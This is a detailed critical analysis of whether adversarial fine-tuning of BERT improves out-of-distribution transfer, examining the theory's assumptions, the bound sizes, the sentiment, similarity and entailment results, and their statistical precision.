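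Together, the results show that the worst-case loss on nearby distributions is at most a small multiple of the lowest achievable adversarial loss, plus terms of order 1/√*n* and 1/*T*, ignoring logarithms, where *n* is the number of texts and *T* is the number of updates. Ten times as many updates would cut the 1/*T* term to a tenth, while halving the 1/√*n* term would take four times as many texts.

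### Which assumptions hold for BERT

Theorems 1 and 2 assume independently drawn training texts, inputs in a bounded region, and a loss between 0 and *M*. The bound on the loss is a mild condition because, although the fine-tuning loss has no general upper limit, a fixed network has a maximum loss on bounded inputs. The theorems also treat the inputs as fixed points, which is a problem because BERT's word embeddings change during fine-tuning.

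Besides smooth gradients, Theorem 3 requires a much stronger condition, that every stationary point of the adversarial training loss is a global minimum. Yi and colleagues cite results of this kind for networks with many more parameters than training examples, and BERT-base fits that description on SST-2. Yet fine-tuning can get stuck, as the failed PGD and FreeAT runs on RoBERTa-large showed. A poor learning rate could also explain those failures, but they make the condition hard to take for granted.

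The theorem also requires strong concavity, meaning that within the ball the loss must curve downwards in every direction of the perturbation. This is doubtful even for a classifier as simple as logistic regression, where the loss curves upwards along the direction of the weights and is flat in all others, however small the ball. Yi and colleagues nevertheless consider the assumption reasonable for small perturbations. Its failure may do little practical harm, because the loss is almost linear in a tiny ball and a single gradient step then finds nearly the worst perturbation, but this argument is not part of Theorem 3.

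### The size of the bound

Yi and colleagues took their BERT measurements on inputs of 128 tokens with 768 coordinates each, so *d* is 98,304. Their L-infinity training radius of 0.001 corresponds to 2*r* in the theorem, so *r* is 0.0005. Even if the data diameter *B* were only 1, and two texts that differ in a single word are often further apart than that, the exponent 2*B*/*r*² + 1 would be about 8 million. The limit on the number of cells, 196,608 to that power, would have about 42 million digits, while SST-2 has 67,000 training examples. The resulting bound is far above *M*, so it carries no information, because the loss cannot exceed *M* anyway.

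A smaller diameter would not solve this, because the square root is about 1.4 for SST-2 even at *B* = 0. With the L2 radius of 1.0, the bound in Theorem 2 is tighter. The exponent falls to 9 at the same diameter, but that still allows about 4 × 10⁴⁷ cells.

The proof has a more basic problem than its loose estimate of *N*. It relies on unseen texts sharing a cell with a training text, but when cells are 0.0005 across, two different texts almost never share one. The proof therefore cannot explain why BERT correctly classifies unseen reviews from the same source as its training data, let alone reviews from another source.

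### Whether a change of genre lies inside the ball

In *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2020) measured distances between BERT's word embeddings. The mean L2 distance from a word to its three nearest neighbours was 0.77 for the hundred most frequent words and 1.30 for the rarest group they examined. If two 768-dimensional embeddings are 0.77 apart, some coordinate must differ by at least 0.028, which is 28 times the L-infinity training radius. At a distance of 1.30, some coordinate must differ by at least 47 times the radius.

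Direct measurements on BERT-tiny, a much smaller related model, give a similar result. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports the L-infinity distance from each of the 30,522 pieces in the model's vocabulary to the nearest other piece. The median is 0.106 and the minimum is 0.030, so even the closest pair is 30 times 0.001 apart. The replacements that move a text's embeddings least also have little to do with genre. In *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025), they mostly involved punctuation marks and numbers.

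Under W∞, every text must have a counterpart within the radius. Unless BERT-base contains pairs of pieces far closer than these averages, the only real text within the radius of any real text is itself, so the training distribution is the only distribution of real texts inside the ball.

The L2 ball of radius 1.0 can contain one swap of a common word, at a distance of 0.77, but usually not two. The guarantee in Theorem 2 covers smaller changes. At κ = 0.1, a training radius of 1.0 gives *r* = 0.05, and replacing one word in one review out of 400, at a distance of 1, already reaches this limit. Going from SST-2 to IMDb changes nearly every position.

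Yi and colleagues exclude distant shifts, such as a change from photographs to cartoons, where most pixels differ and the bounds become vacuous. A change of genre alters the words in a text to a similar degree, so their text experiment tests a broader hypothesis than the one they proved.

### Whether a loose bound can still be informative

A defender can reply that a bound may identify the right quantity even if it is loose. If models that are more stable near their training texts also tend to be more stable further away, input-robustness could predict transfer even though the theorem guarantees nothing at that distance.

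Image experiments by Yi and colleagues give this reply some support. They trained on clean CIFAR-10 pictures and tested on corrupted ones. At the strongest level of random (Gaussian) noise, adversarial training under an L-infinity limit raised accuracy from 34.8% to 80.2%, but accuracy on pictures with altered contrast fell from 36.8% to 16.1%. They suggest that such corruptions shrink the pixel values, which makes the same radius relatively large, and smaller radii did work better there. The largest gains thus came on corruptions that, like the training perturbations, scatter small changes over the whole picture, whereas replacing words is a different kind of change.

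Adversarial training has also improved performance under shifts too large for small perturbations to cover. In *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification*, Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues (2025) trained models on recordings aimed at individual birds and tested them on recordings from unattended microphones, with different equipment and background noise. Adversarial training improved average precision by up to 10.5% relative to ordinary training. However, their method perturbs the model's weights as well as its inputs, so robustness to input perturbations may not explain the whole gain.

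The reply also replaces a theorem with the empirical conjecture that, among models with similar in-distribution scores, the more robust ones transfer better. The comparison has to be among models with similar scores because a model that gives every text the same output is perfectly robust but useless. Testing the conjecture would require measuring the robustness of many fine-tuned models and comparing it with their OOD scores.

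### Pretraining as a more robust starting point

Yi and colleagues extend the argument to pretraining. Let *Q*₀ be the pretraining distribution, and suppose the pretrained model's worst-case loss within a W∞ radius of *Q*₀ is at most κ. Theorem 4 then limits its worst-case loss around the fine-tuning distribution *P*₀ to

$$\kappa+2M\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P_0,Q_0)$$

TV is the total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The bound is informative only if TV is below one half. Hardly any film review appears word for word in Wikipedia or the books BERT was trained on, so the distributions of reviews and pretraining data over whole texts barely overlap, and the bound is close to 2*M*. Theorem 5, the version for W₂, also requires a low loss over a larger radius around *Q*₀, and when TV is near 1, that radius exceeds the diameter of the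 data. Both theorems describe the model before fine-tuning begins, when BERT's classification layer still has random weights.

Yi and colleagues measured how much perturbing the embeddings of texts from MRPC and CoLA changed the vectors after the last layer, using the same L-infinity settings as in training. They compared BERT, RoBERTa and a network of the same design with random weights. RoBERTa's vectors changed least and the random network's most. Hendrycks and colleagues had found that RoBERTa also performed better than BERT on OOD data, and Yi and colleagues suggest that robustness explains the difference. They add that predicting masked words may itself teach a model to cope with damaged input.

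Three models is a small sample, though, and RoBERTa had more training data and more updates than BERT, either of which could improve both robustness and transfer without one causing the other. The comparison with the random network has a further problem, because the same perturbation is about twice as large relative to that network's embeddings as it is relative to BERT's. The random network's weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, so a word embedding of 768 coordinates has a length of about 0.55, whereas Li and colleagues found average lengths of 0.95 to 1.45 in BERT. Yi and colleagues also used cosine similarity, which corrects for the scale of the final vectors but not for that of the inputs.

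Liu and colleagues ran a more direct test by making pretraining itself adversarial. Their method, ALUM, adds a penalty on output changes, like the one in SMART, to BERT's pretraining objective. They pretrained BERT-base on Wikipedia for a million steps and applied the penalty only in the second half. Since adversarial steps take longer, they also trained a control for 1.6 million ordinary steps, which took roughly the same time. All three models in the table then went through standard fine-tuning. Adversarial SQuAD adds misleading sentences to the passages of SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test.

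| Pretraining | MNLI, familiar genres | MNLI, unfamiliar genres | SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | Adversarial SQuAD (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 1 million steps | 84.5 | 84.4 | 88.5 | 54.0 |
| Standard, 1.6 million steps | 85.0 | 84.8 | 89.6 | 56.2 |
| ALUM, 1 million steps | 85.8 | 86.1 | 90.8 | 60.4 |

ALUM scored 0.8 points higher than the longer-trained control on familiar genres and 1.3 points higher on unfamiliar ones. Its advantage was 1.2 points on ordinary SQuAD and 4.2 points on the adversarial version. We would expect this pattern if robustness helped transfer. ALUM also raised scores by 0.8 to 2.3 points on three tasks that involve finding biomedical names, but Liu and colleagues compared it only with the shorter standard run on those tasks. The fine-tuning data for those tasks was also biomedical, so the shift was between pretraining and fine-tuning.

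These results support adversarial pretraining more than they support the theory. Liu and colleagues used a radius of 0.00001, which is a hundredth of the radius in the 2021 experiment and about 3,000 times smaller than the closest swap in BERT-tiny. That is too small to include any change of wording. They guessed instead that perturbing embeddings tends to produce inputs more like natural data than perturbing raw inputs does, and left the theory to future work. Li and colleagues' measurements give some reason to doubt this guess, since they describe the space around rare words as sparse, with "holes" where meaning is poorly defined.

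### Later theory: shared perturbations and spurious features

Later work has distinguished two kinds of shift that a single Wasserstein radius does not separate. In a diversity shift, the test data contains features that never occurred in training, such as unfamiliar slang. In a correlation shift, familiar features change their relation to the label. For example, an actor's name might appear with praise in one collection of reviews and with complaints in another. A change of genre can involve both kinds of shift.

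Xin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Connection between Invariant Learning and Adversarial Training for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, compared perturbing each example separately with applying one shared perturbation to a whole training domain. For a small radius ε, the two methods add these penalties to the ordinary loss:

$$\text{separate: }\ \epsilon\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_x L\|\qquad\qquad\text{shared: }\ \epsilon\,\big\|\mathbb{E}\,\nabla_x L\big\|$$

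If two examples have gradients of 1 and −1 along some coordinate, the penalty is ε with separate perturbations and zero with a shared one, because the gradients cancel. Separate perturbations penalise all sensitivity to the input, including to features that matter for the task, while a shared perturbation penalises only sensitivity common to the domain.

The shared version is closely related to invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every training domain. Xin and colleagues prove that the usual penalty in invariant risk minimisation is the square of a reweighted form of the shared penalty. In their image experiments, separate perturbations raised accuracy slightly on one of two datasets dominated by diversity shift, from 81.5% to 82.0%, and made no difference on the other. On the two datasets dominated by correlation shift, separate perturbations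 lowered accuracy from 58.5% to 57.9% and from 72.1% to 70.5%, while shared perturbations raised it to 68.4% and 72.6%.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization by Adversarial Training with Structured Priors*, argue that the Wasserstein framework is less practical for real shifts because these are diverse. Their method applies the same mixture of a few perturbations to every example in a domain. Average accuracy over four sets of natural images was 72.9% with ordinary training, 72.7% with separate perturbations for each example and 73.9% with shared ones. They also analyse a linear classifier that can tell cows from camels by the animal or by the background. With ordinary training, a lower bound on the classifier's reliance on the background rises as the link between animal and background gets stronger, but with shared perturbations it need not rise,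 under a condition on the constants. The theorem is weaker support than the experiments because a lower bound doesn't show how large the reliance is.

Adversarial fine-tuning of BERT computes a separate perturbation for each text and usually uses training data from only one source. The theory in both papers therefore supports it less than it supports methods that use shared perturbations, although neither paper includes experiments on text.

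Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, show that adversarial training can make transfer worse. They study linear regression with core features, which remain predictive, and spurious ones, which may not. Adversarial training with L2-bounded perturbations increases reliance on the spurious features. With L-infinity bounds, it does so only if the spurious features have a larger scale than the core ones.

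Suppose, for example, that one core and one spurious feature have the same scale and always agree in training. A model that puts a weight of 1 on the core feature then makes the same predictions as a model that puts 0.5 on each. An L2 adversary can change a prediction by the radius times the L2 norm of the weights, which is 1 for the first model and 0.71 for the second, so L2 adversarial training favours the second. An L-infinity adversary can change a prediction by the radius times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 1 for both, so neither model has an advantage. If the spurious feature stops agreeing with the core one in data from a new source, the first model still predicts correctly and the second does not, although the second is more robust to L2 perturbations.

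## What the experiment on sentiment, similarity and entailment showed

To test their theory on text, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on one source and tested it on another, using eight pairs of sources across three tasks. They compared two kinds of adversarial fine-tuning with standard fine-tuning on each pair, and adversarial fine-tuning gave a higher OOD score in 13 of the 16 comparisons. Most of the gains are between one and two points, and several of the test sets are small enough for chance to produce differences of that size. Yi and colleagues also report only one score for each method on each pair, and don't say how much it would vary if they repeated the training.

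### The test pairs

The pairs come from Hendrycks and colleagues, who wanted naturally occurring changes of source rather than texts rewritten to fool a model. They either split one dataset by the recorded source of each text or paired two datasets for the same task.

The sentiment experiment paired two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDb. Each set served once as training data and once as test data, and the metric was accuracy.

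The similarity task uses STS-B, a collection of sentence pairs that people have rated from 0 (unrelated) to 5 (same meaning). Even short sentences can be hard to compare. *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of "A man is carrying a canoe with a dog" and "A dog is carrying a man in a canoe", which people rated 1.8 and five leading systems of the time rated between 3.2 and 5.0. A model's score is the correlation between its ratings and the human ratings, multiplied by 100, so rating every pair one point too high does not lower the score.

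Hendrycks and colleagues used four sources from STS-B. MSRvid (video descriptions) and Images (picture descriptions) contain captions, while MSRpar (sentences from news articles) and Headlines contain news. The researchers trained on each source and tested on the other source of the same genre, so none of the four train-test pairs involves a change of genre. The training sets are small, with 1,999 sentence pairs for Headlines and 1,000 for each of the others.

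In the entailment task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The examples come from MNLI, a dataset. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced it. Its first sentences come from ten genres of American English, and paid annotators wrote the second ones. For "Met my first girlfriend that way", from a recorded conversation, an annotator wrote the contradiction "I didn't meet my first girlfriend until later". Hendrycks and colleagues trained on Telephone, a set of about 83,000 examples based on phone calls from 1990 and 1991. They tested on Face-to-face, which contains transcribed conversations, and on Letters, which come from charity fundraising.

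The change from Telephone to Letters is milder than it sounds, because the same pool of annotators wrote the second sentence in every genre, following similar instructions. The best model Williams and colleagues tried, which predates BERT, scored 72.3% on genres in its training data and 72.1% on other genres.

Yi and colleagues left out three of the seven datasets that Hendrycks and colleagues used. The first, restaurant reviews divided by cuisine, would have added little, because BERT lost almost no accuracy when the cuisine changed. The second, Amazon reviews, contains the most extreme shift in Hendrycks and colleagues' study, from baby clothes to music, and BERT did badly on it. The third is a reading-comprehension test built from two news outlets. The experiment therefore covers moderate shifts, on which standard BERT already does fairly well.

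### The results by task

The table gives all the scores that Yi and colleagues report for BERT-base. Rows with the same source in both columns show in-distribution scores, and the other eight show OOD scores.

| Trained on | Tested on | Standard | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | SST-2 | 93.57 | 93.57 | 93.92 |
| SST-2 | IMDb | 90.06 | 91.50 | 91.32 |
| IMDb | IMDb | 94.36 | 94.88 | 94.68 |
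| IMDb | SST-2 | 87.00 | 88.53 | 88.07 |
| Telephone | Telephone | 83.01 | 83.16 | 82.90 |
| Telephone | Letters | 82.45 | 83.76 | 84.07 |
| Telephone | Face-to-face | 81.56 | 83.59 | 83.59 |
| Images | Images | 98.38 | 97.81 | 96.39 |
| Images | MSRvid | 89.52 | 90.61 | 90.09 |
| MSRvid | MSRvid | 98.55 | 97.45 | 96.65 |
| MSRvid | Images | 84.12 | 83.63 | 83.11 |
| Headlines | Headlines | 97.59 | 96.73 | 95.75 |
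| Headlines | MSRpar | 62.07 | 64.48 | 67.67 |
| MSRpar | MSRpar | 97.55 | 97.33 | 97.55 |
| MSRpar | Headlines | 75.58 | 75.27 | 76.12 |

On sentiment, adversarial fine-tuning improved the OOD score in both directions and under both limits. When the model was trained on SST-2, adversarial fine-tuning with the L2 limit cut its error rate on IMDb reviews from 9.9% to 8.5%, removing about one error in seven. When it was trained on IMDb, the error rate on SST-2 fell from 13.0% to 11.5%.

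On entailment, accuracy on Telephone, the training genre, changed by at most 0.15 points. Accuracy on Letters rose by 1.31 points under the L2 limit and 1.62 under the L-infinity limit, and accuracy on Face-to-face rose by 2.03 points under both. This fits the theory better than Zhu and colleagues' earlier MNLI result, where familiar and unfamiliar genres improved almost equally. However, Zhu and colleagues trained on five genres at once, while Yi and colleagues trained on one.

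The similarity results are mixed, with five gains and three losses in eight comparisons. The largest gain in the table came from fine-tuning on Headlines and testing on MSRpar, where the correlation rose from 62.07 to 64.48 with the L2 limit and to 67.67 with the L-infinity limit. The share of the variation in human ratings that the model's ratings can account for, which is the square of the correlation, rose from 39% to 42% and 46%. From MSRvid to Images, standard fine-tuning did best, with 84.12 against 83.63 and 83.11 for the two adversarial versions. From MSRpar to Headlines, the L2 version lost 0.31 points and the L-infinity version gained 0.54.

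A better pretrained model makes a larger difference than any of this. When Hendrycks and colleagues applied standard fine-tuning to RoBERTa-large, it scored 4.5 points higher than BERT-large on IMDb after training on SST-2. Its advantage was 4.9 points on Letters, 6.2 on Face-to-face, and 11.9 on MSRpar after training on Headlines.

### Why the generalisation gap misleads

Yi and colleagues report the generalisation gap next to each OOD score and cite the smaller gaps as support for their theory. Adversarial fine-tuning can also improve in-distribution scores, so a higher OOD score might only reflect a model that is better overall. Subtracting the in-distribution score is meant to remove this general benefit.

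The gap between in-distribution and OOD scores narrowed in 15 of the 16 comparisons, and the OOD score rose in 13. On STS-B, the in-distribution scores mostly fell, so there was no general improvement for the gap to correct for, and a narrower gap did not always mean a better OOD score. From MSRvid to Images with the L-infinity limit, the in-distribution score fell by 1.90 points and the OOD score by 1.01, so the gap shrank from 14.43 to 13.54 even though the model got worse on both sources. The L-infinity version has the smallest gap of the three models on this pair, but also the lowest OOD score.

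Lower in-distribution scores also make the benefit look larger than it is where the OOD score did rise. From Images to MSRvid with the L-infinity limit, the gap narrowed by 2.56 points, of which 0.57 came from better performance on MSRvid and 1.99 from worse performance on Images. From Headlines to MSRpar, the gap narrowed by 7.44 points, and most of this, 5.60 points, came from better performance on MSRpar.

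On sentiment and entailment, the in-distribution scores hardly changed, so the gap narrowed mainly because the OOD scores rose. But the gap can narrow this way without any special benefit for unfamiliar text. If a method removed one error in ten everywhere, a model with 6% errors on familiar text and 13% on unfamiliar text would gain 0.6 points on the first and 1.3 on the second, narrowing the gap by 0.7 points. The results for training on IMDb with the L2 limit look rather like this, with errors falling by 9% on IMDb and 12% on SST-2. With training on SST-2 instead, errors did not change on SST-2 but fell by 14% on IMDb. On entailment, errors fell by 1% on Telephone, 7% on Letters and 11% on Face-to-face. These last two sets of results suggest a benefit specific to unfamiliar text, if they are not due to chance.

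The size of a gap also depends on how hard the two sources are. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023), a study of more than 14,000 shifts, found that a large drop from the in-distribution score often means only that the new source is harder. It recommends also measuring the drop from the score of a model trained on the new source itself, which it calls the target drop. The BERT-base scores of Hendrycks and colleagues show how much this can matter:

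| Shift | Score on new source | Drop from training source's own score | Target drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headlines to MSRpar | 69.9 | 17.1 | 8.9 |
| MSRpar to Headlines | 73.0 | 5.8 | 14.0 |

The usual gap is three times as large for the move from Headlines to MSRpar as for the reverse, but the target drop is smaller, because even a model trained on MSRpar scores only 78.8 on it. Similarly, adversarially fine-tuned models scored higher on Letters than on Telephone, the genre they were trained on, because Letters is easier. Standard BERT also did better on Letters when Hendrycks and colleagues tested it, and so did the older model that Williams and colleagues trained on all five genres.

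When two training methods are compared by their OOD scores on the same pair, differences in difficulty do not distort the comparison, because both methods are tested on the same texts.

### Differences from the earlier baselines

Yi and colleagues and Hendrycks and colleagues both applied standard fine-tuning to BERT-base on the same pairs, but their baselines differ more than expected on STS-B.

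| Shift | In-distribution, Hendrycks | In-distribution, Yi | OOD, Hendrycks | OOD, Yi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images to MSRvid | 91.8 | 98.4 | 89.5 | 89.5 |
| MSRvid to Images | 92.4 | 98.6 | 85.8 | 84.1 |
| Headlines to MSRpar | 87.0 | 97.6 | 69.9 | 62.1 |
| MSRpar to Headlines | 78.8 | 97.6 | 73.0 | 75.6 |
| SST-2 to IMDb | 91.9 | 93.6 | 87.5 | 90.1 |
| IMDb to SST-2 | 91.8 | 94.4 | 87.6 | 87.0 |
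| Telephone to Letters | 81.4 | 83.0 | 82.3 | 82.5 |
| Telephone to Face-to-face | 81.4 | 83.0 | 80.8 | 81.6 |

The in-distribution correlations of 97.6 to 98.6 are surprisingly high. On MSRpar, BERT-base scores 18.8 points higher than it did in the earlier study, and 10.8 points higher than RoBERTa-large did in that study. Yi and colleagues do not explain the difference.

This may be because the sentence pairs used for the in-distribution scores overlapped with the training data, though that is only an inference. After up to ten passes over 1,000 pairs, a model with 110 million parameters can reproduce the training ratings almost perfectly. Overlap would explain why the four sources have nearly equal scores, even though MSRpar was much harder than the others in the earlier study. It would also explain why adversarial fine-tuning mostly lowers these scores, since perturbing the inputs makes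 individual examples harder to memorise. If so, the lower in-distribution scores on STS-B are not evidence of worse performance on familiar text, and the gaps on STS-B partly measure ordinary overfitting. Overlap would not affect the OOD scores.

From Headlines to MSRpar, standard fine-tuning had an OOD score of 62.1 in the 2021 experiment, compared with 69.9 in the earlier one. Adversarial fine-tuning raised the 2021 score to 67.7, the largest gain in the table, but this was still below the earlier standard model. It may have made up for something that went wrong in the baseline. Training for too long may be the cause, but the same settings gave a better baseline than the earlier one from MSRpar to Headlines. Scores from Headlines to MSRpar may also just be erratic, since BERT-large scored only 63.6 in the earlier study, well below BERT-base.

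When trained on MSRvid and tested on Images, all three of Yi and colleagues' models score below the earlier baseline of 85.8. When trained on SST-2 and tested on IMDb, their standard model scores 2.6 points above the earlier one, a larger difference than the 1.4 points that adversarial fine-tuning added. The two groups may have cut long reviews at different lengths or trained for different numbers of passes. The two baselines differ by more than 1.5 points on four of the eight pairs, so ordinary choices in standard fine-tuning can affect results as much as the adversarial perturbations do. Both methods used the same settings within the 2021 experiment, so comparing them there is fairer than comparing results across studies, but the experiment doesn't show that the gains would remain with a better-tuned baseline.

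### How precise the scores are

A test set is a sample, and another sample from the same source would give a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this chance deviation. For an accuracy *p* on *n* texts and for a correlation *r* on *n* sentence pairs, it is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{1-r^2}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

Yi and colleagues do not say how many texts they tested on, but the published dataset sizes limit the possibilities. *Sentiment Analysis through LLM Negotiations* (2023) lists 25,000 test reviews for IMDb, and 872 development and 1,821 test reviews for SST-2. An accuracy of 88.53% corresponds to 772 correct answers out of 872, and no number of correct answers out of 1,821 gives that percentage, so they probably used the SST-2 development set. MNLI has 2,000 development examples per genre, of which about 1,960 have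 a label that most annotators agreed on. STS-B has 250 development and 250 test pairs from each of the four sources.

An accuracy of 87% on 872 SST-2 examples has a standard error of √(0.87 × 0.13 / 872), or 1.1 points. A correlation of 0.62 on 250 pairs has a standard error of (1 − 0.62²) / √249, or 3.9 points. The table compares the standard error of each baseline score with the changes under adversarial fine-tuning.

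| Shift | Assumed test size | Standard error of baseline | Change, L2 | Change, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 to IMDb | 25,000 | 0.2 | +1.44 | +1.26 |
| IMDb to SST-2 | 872 | 1.1 | +1.53 | +1.07 |
| Telephone to Letters | 1,960 | 0.9 | +1.31 | +1.62 |
| Telephone to Face-to-face | 1,960 | 0.9 | +2.03 | +2.03 |
| Images to MSRvid | 250 | 1.3 | +1.09 | +0.57 |
| MSRvid to Images | 250 | 1.9 | −0.49 | −1.01 |
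| Headlines to MSRpar | 250 | 3.9 | +2.41 | +5.60 |
| MSRpar to Headlines | 250 | 2.7 | −0.31 | +0.54 |

These standard errors apply to single scores. Comparing two models on the same texts is usually more precise, because an unusually hard sample lowers both scores. The comparison depends on how often one model is right where the other is wrong. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) describes McNemar's test as the standard method for this situation. If only the new method is right on *b* texts and only the old one is right on *c* texts, the test computes (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*). A value above 3.84 would occur less than 5% of the time if the two models were equally good.

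When fine-tuned on IMDb and tested on SST-2, the L2 adversarially trained model got about 13 more reviews right than the standard model. That difference is statistically significant only if there are fewer than 44 reviews, out of 872, that one model got right and the other got wrong. The L-infinity model got about 9 more right than the standard model, and for it the limit is 21 reviews. Yi and colleagues describe their models as "significantly better" on OOD data, but they report neither a significance test nor the number of reviews that only one model got right.

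McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the entailment dataset MNLI, and two of these models gave the same label to 93.1% of held-out examples on average. If a standard and an adversarially fine-tuned model agree equally often, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy on 1,960 examples is at most √(0.069 / 1,960), or 0.6 points. It rises to 0.7 points if they disagree on 10% of the examples. The gain of 2.03 points on Face-to-face is then about three standard errors, and the gains on Letters are about two to two and a half. The IMDb gains are about five standard errors even if the two models' errors are unrelated.

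On STS-B, two models can be compared more precisely when their ratings are more closely correlated. Williams's test, which Cer and colleagues used to compare the systems in their competition, accounts for this. On 250 pairs, the rise from 62.07 to 67.67 is significant at the 5% level if the two models' ratings have a correlation of about 0.81 or more. The correlation may well be that high for two versions of BERT trained on the same headlines. The rise to 64.48 with the L2 limit would be significant only with a correlation of about 0.97 or more. The other STS-B changes, including the losses from MSRvid to Images, are smaller than the standard error of a single score.

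Yi and colleagues could make the MSRpar result firmer by testing on all 1,500 of its sentence pairs in STS-B, which is legitimate for a model trained only on Headlines. The baseline's standard error would then fall from 3.9 points to 1.6, and the L-infinity gain would be significant even without close agreement between the models.

Card and colleagues also estimated how large an improvement must be for an experiment to detect it 80% of the time. For the best models of 2020, the estimates were 1.02 points on the SST-2 test set and 0.68 points on the MNLI test set for unfamiliar genres. The 2021 experiment used smaller sets, and scaling the estimates to their size gives about 1.5 points for both. The true threshold is probably higher, because BERT-base makes more errors than those models, which leaves more room for two versions of it to disagree. Most of the gains on SST-2 and MNLI are near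 or below this threshold. Card and colleagues warn that in such experiments, the improvements that reach significance tend to overstate the real effect.

### Variation between fine-tuning runs

Training involves randomness that a larger test set does not remove. A number called the seed determines the random initial weights of the new classification layer and the random order of the training examples, so runs with different seeds produce different models.

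These models are usually about equally good on familiar text. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs of BERT-base on MRPC, a paraphrase task. The standard deviation of the error rate was 0.80 points on the test set, but only an estimated 0.21 on an unlimited supply of such text. Most of the variation came from which test sentences each model happened to get right. For BERT-large the two figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its runs did differ in quality.

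Even BERT-base's accuracy on unfamiliar text can vary widely from seed to seed. The 100 models of McCoy and colleagues differed only in their seeds, and all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on familiar MNLI genres. They were then tested on HANS, a set of entailment examples designed to expose models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from the same words. A model that uses it will wrongly conclude from "The doctor visited the lawyer" that the lawyer visited the doctor. On examples that swap subject and object like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points. Across all the examples where the word-overlap shortcut fails, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%.

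The models seem to have settled on different solutions during training. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that they fall into two groups, one that uses syntax and one that treats sentences almost as unordered collections of words. The two groups occupy separate low-loss regions of the space of possible weights. If each method is run only once, a method could therefore appear to improve OOD performance by many points just because its run ended up in the better region.

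HANS is an artificial test of syntax, and a change from phone calls to letters is unlikely to produce such extreme differences between seeds. The shortcuts that fail on HANS work well on ordinary MNLI examples of any genre. The spread between seeds on the pairs that Yi and colleagues used is probably much smaller than 17 points, but neither they nor Hendrycks and colleagues report it.

If the scores of single runs have a standard deviation of *s*, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 1.41*s*. For a gain to be at least twice that, *s* has to be below 0.5 points for IMDb with the L2 limit, 0.7 for Face-to-face and 2.0 for MSRpar with the L-infinity limit. On familiar MNLI genres, scores varied by 1.2 points over 100 runs, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.25. If scores on unfamiliar genres and sources are only twice as variable, the gain on Face-to-face is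 more than twice the standard deviation of the difference, and the L2 gain on IMDb is about twice.

The eight gains on sentiment and entailment are weaker evidence than eight independent gains would be, because they come from only three training sources, with one standard model for each. The standard model trained on Telephone is the baseline for four of them, so if it scored low by chance, all four gains are inflated. Even if adversarial fine-tuning had no effect, the L2 version would beat the standard version on all three training sources one time in eight because of random seeds alone.

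### Which gains are larger than the noise

The improvement from fine-tuning on SST-2 and testing on IMDb is the least likely to be due to sampling error, because the test set is so large. Sampling error also can't easily explain the improvement on Face-to-face, while the improvement on Letters is borderline. All three could still be partly due to the random seeds. The gain from fine-tuning on IMDb and testing on SST-2 is consistent with these results but would not be convincing by itself.

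The similarity results add little evidence of better transfer. The jump on MSRpar may be real, but its baseline is 7.8 points below the earlier one, and the other changes are too small to interpret in either direction. The main evidence for better transfer in this experiment is therefore the gains of about one to two points in sentiment and entailment. Repeating all 21 models with five seeds each would take 105 runs, many of them on only one or two thousand sentence pairs, and would cut the uncertainty due to seeds by more than half.

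## Does it matter whether the perturbation is limited by L2 or L-infinity?

Yi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT under both L2 and L-infinity limits, and neither was clearly better on out-of-distribution text. The comparison is hard to interpret because the two versions probably differed in how far they moved the word embeddings as well as in the norm.

### What each limit allows

In a film review of 25 tokens (word pieces and special markers), the word "dull" might affect the predicted label far more than any other word. An L2 limit applies to the whole text, so the worst-case perturbation can fall almost entirely on "dull". With a limit of 0.3, the embedding of "dull" could move by almost 0.3, about two-fifths of the average distance (0.77) from a very common word to its nearest neighbours in BERT.

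An L-infinity limit applies to each coordinate separately, so moving one word's embedding less doesn't allow another's to move more. With a limit of 0.001, the embeddings of "dull" and "the" can each move by at most 0.001 × √768, or about 0.028, in L2 distance.

The same calculation over all *d* coordinates of a text converts an L-infinity radius *r* into an L2 size:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty\le r\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\|\delta\|_2\le r\sqrt{d}$$

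The perturbation reaches this maximum when every coordinate moves by *r*. Since *d* is 768 times the number of tokens, making a text four times as long doubles the maximum L2 size under an L-infinity limit, while an L2 limit on the whole text stays the same.

Two perturbations of the same L2 size can raise the loss by different amounts. Moving along the gradient raises it most, at least for small perturbations. Moving every coordinate equally far, each in the direction that raises the loss, achieves about 80% of that increase if the gradient's coordinates follow a normal distribution. This drops to at most about 20% if nearly all of the gradient falls on one word in 25, because most of the movement then goes to words that barely affect the loss.

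### How far the embeddings moved in the 2021 experiment

In theory, the L2 version had a much larger threat model. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, and for a text of that length the L-infinity radius of 0.001 allows perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 0.63. The L2 ball of radius 1.0 therefore contains every perturbation available to the L-infinity version, for any text.

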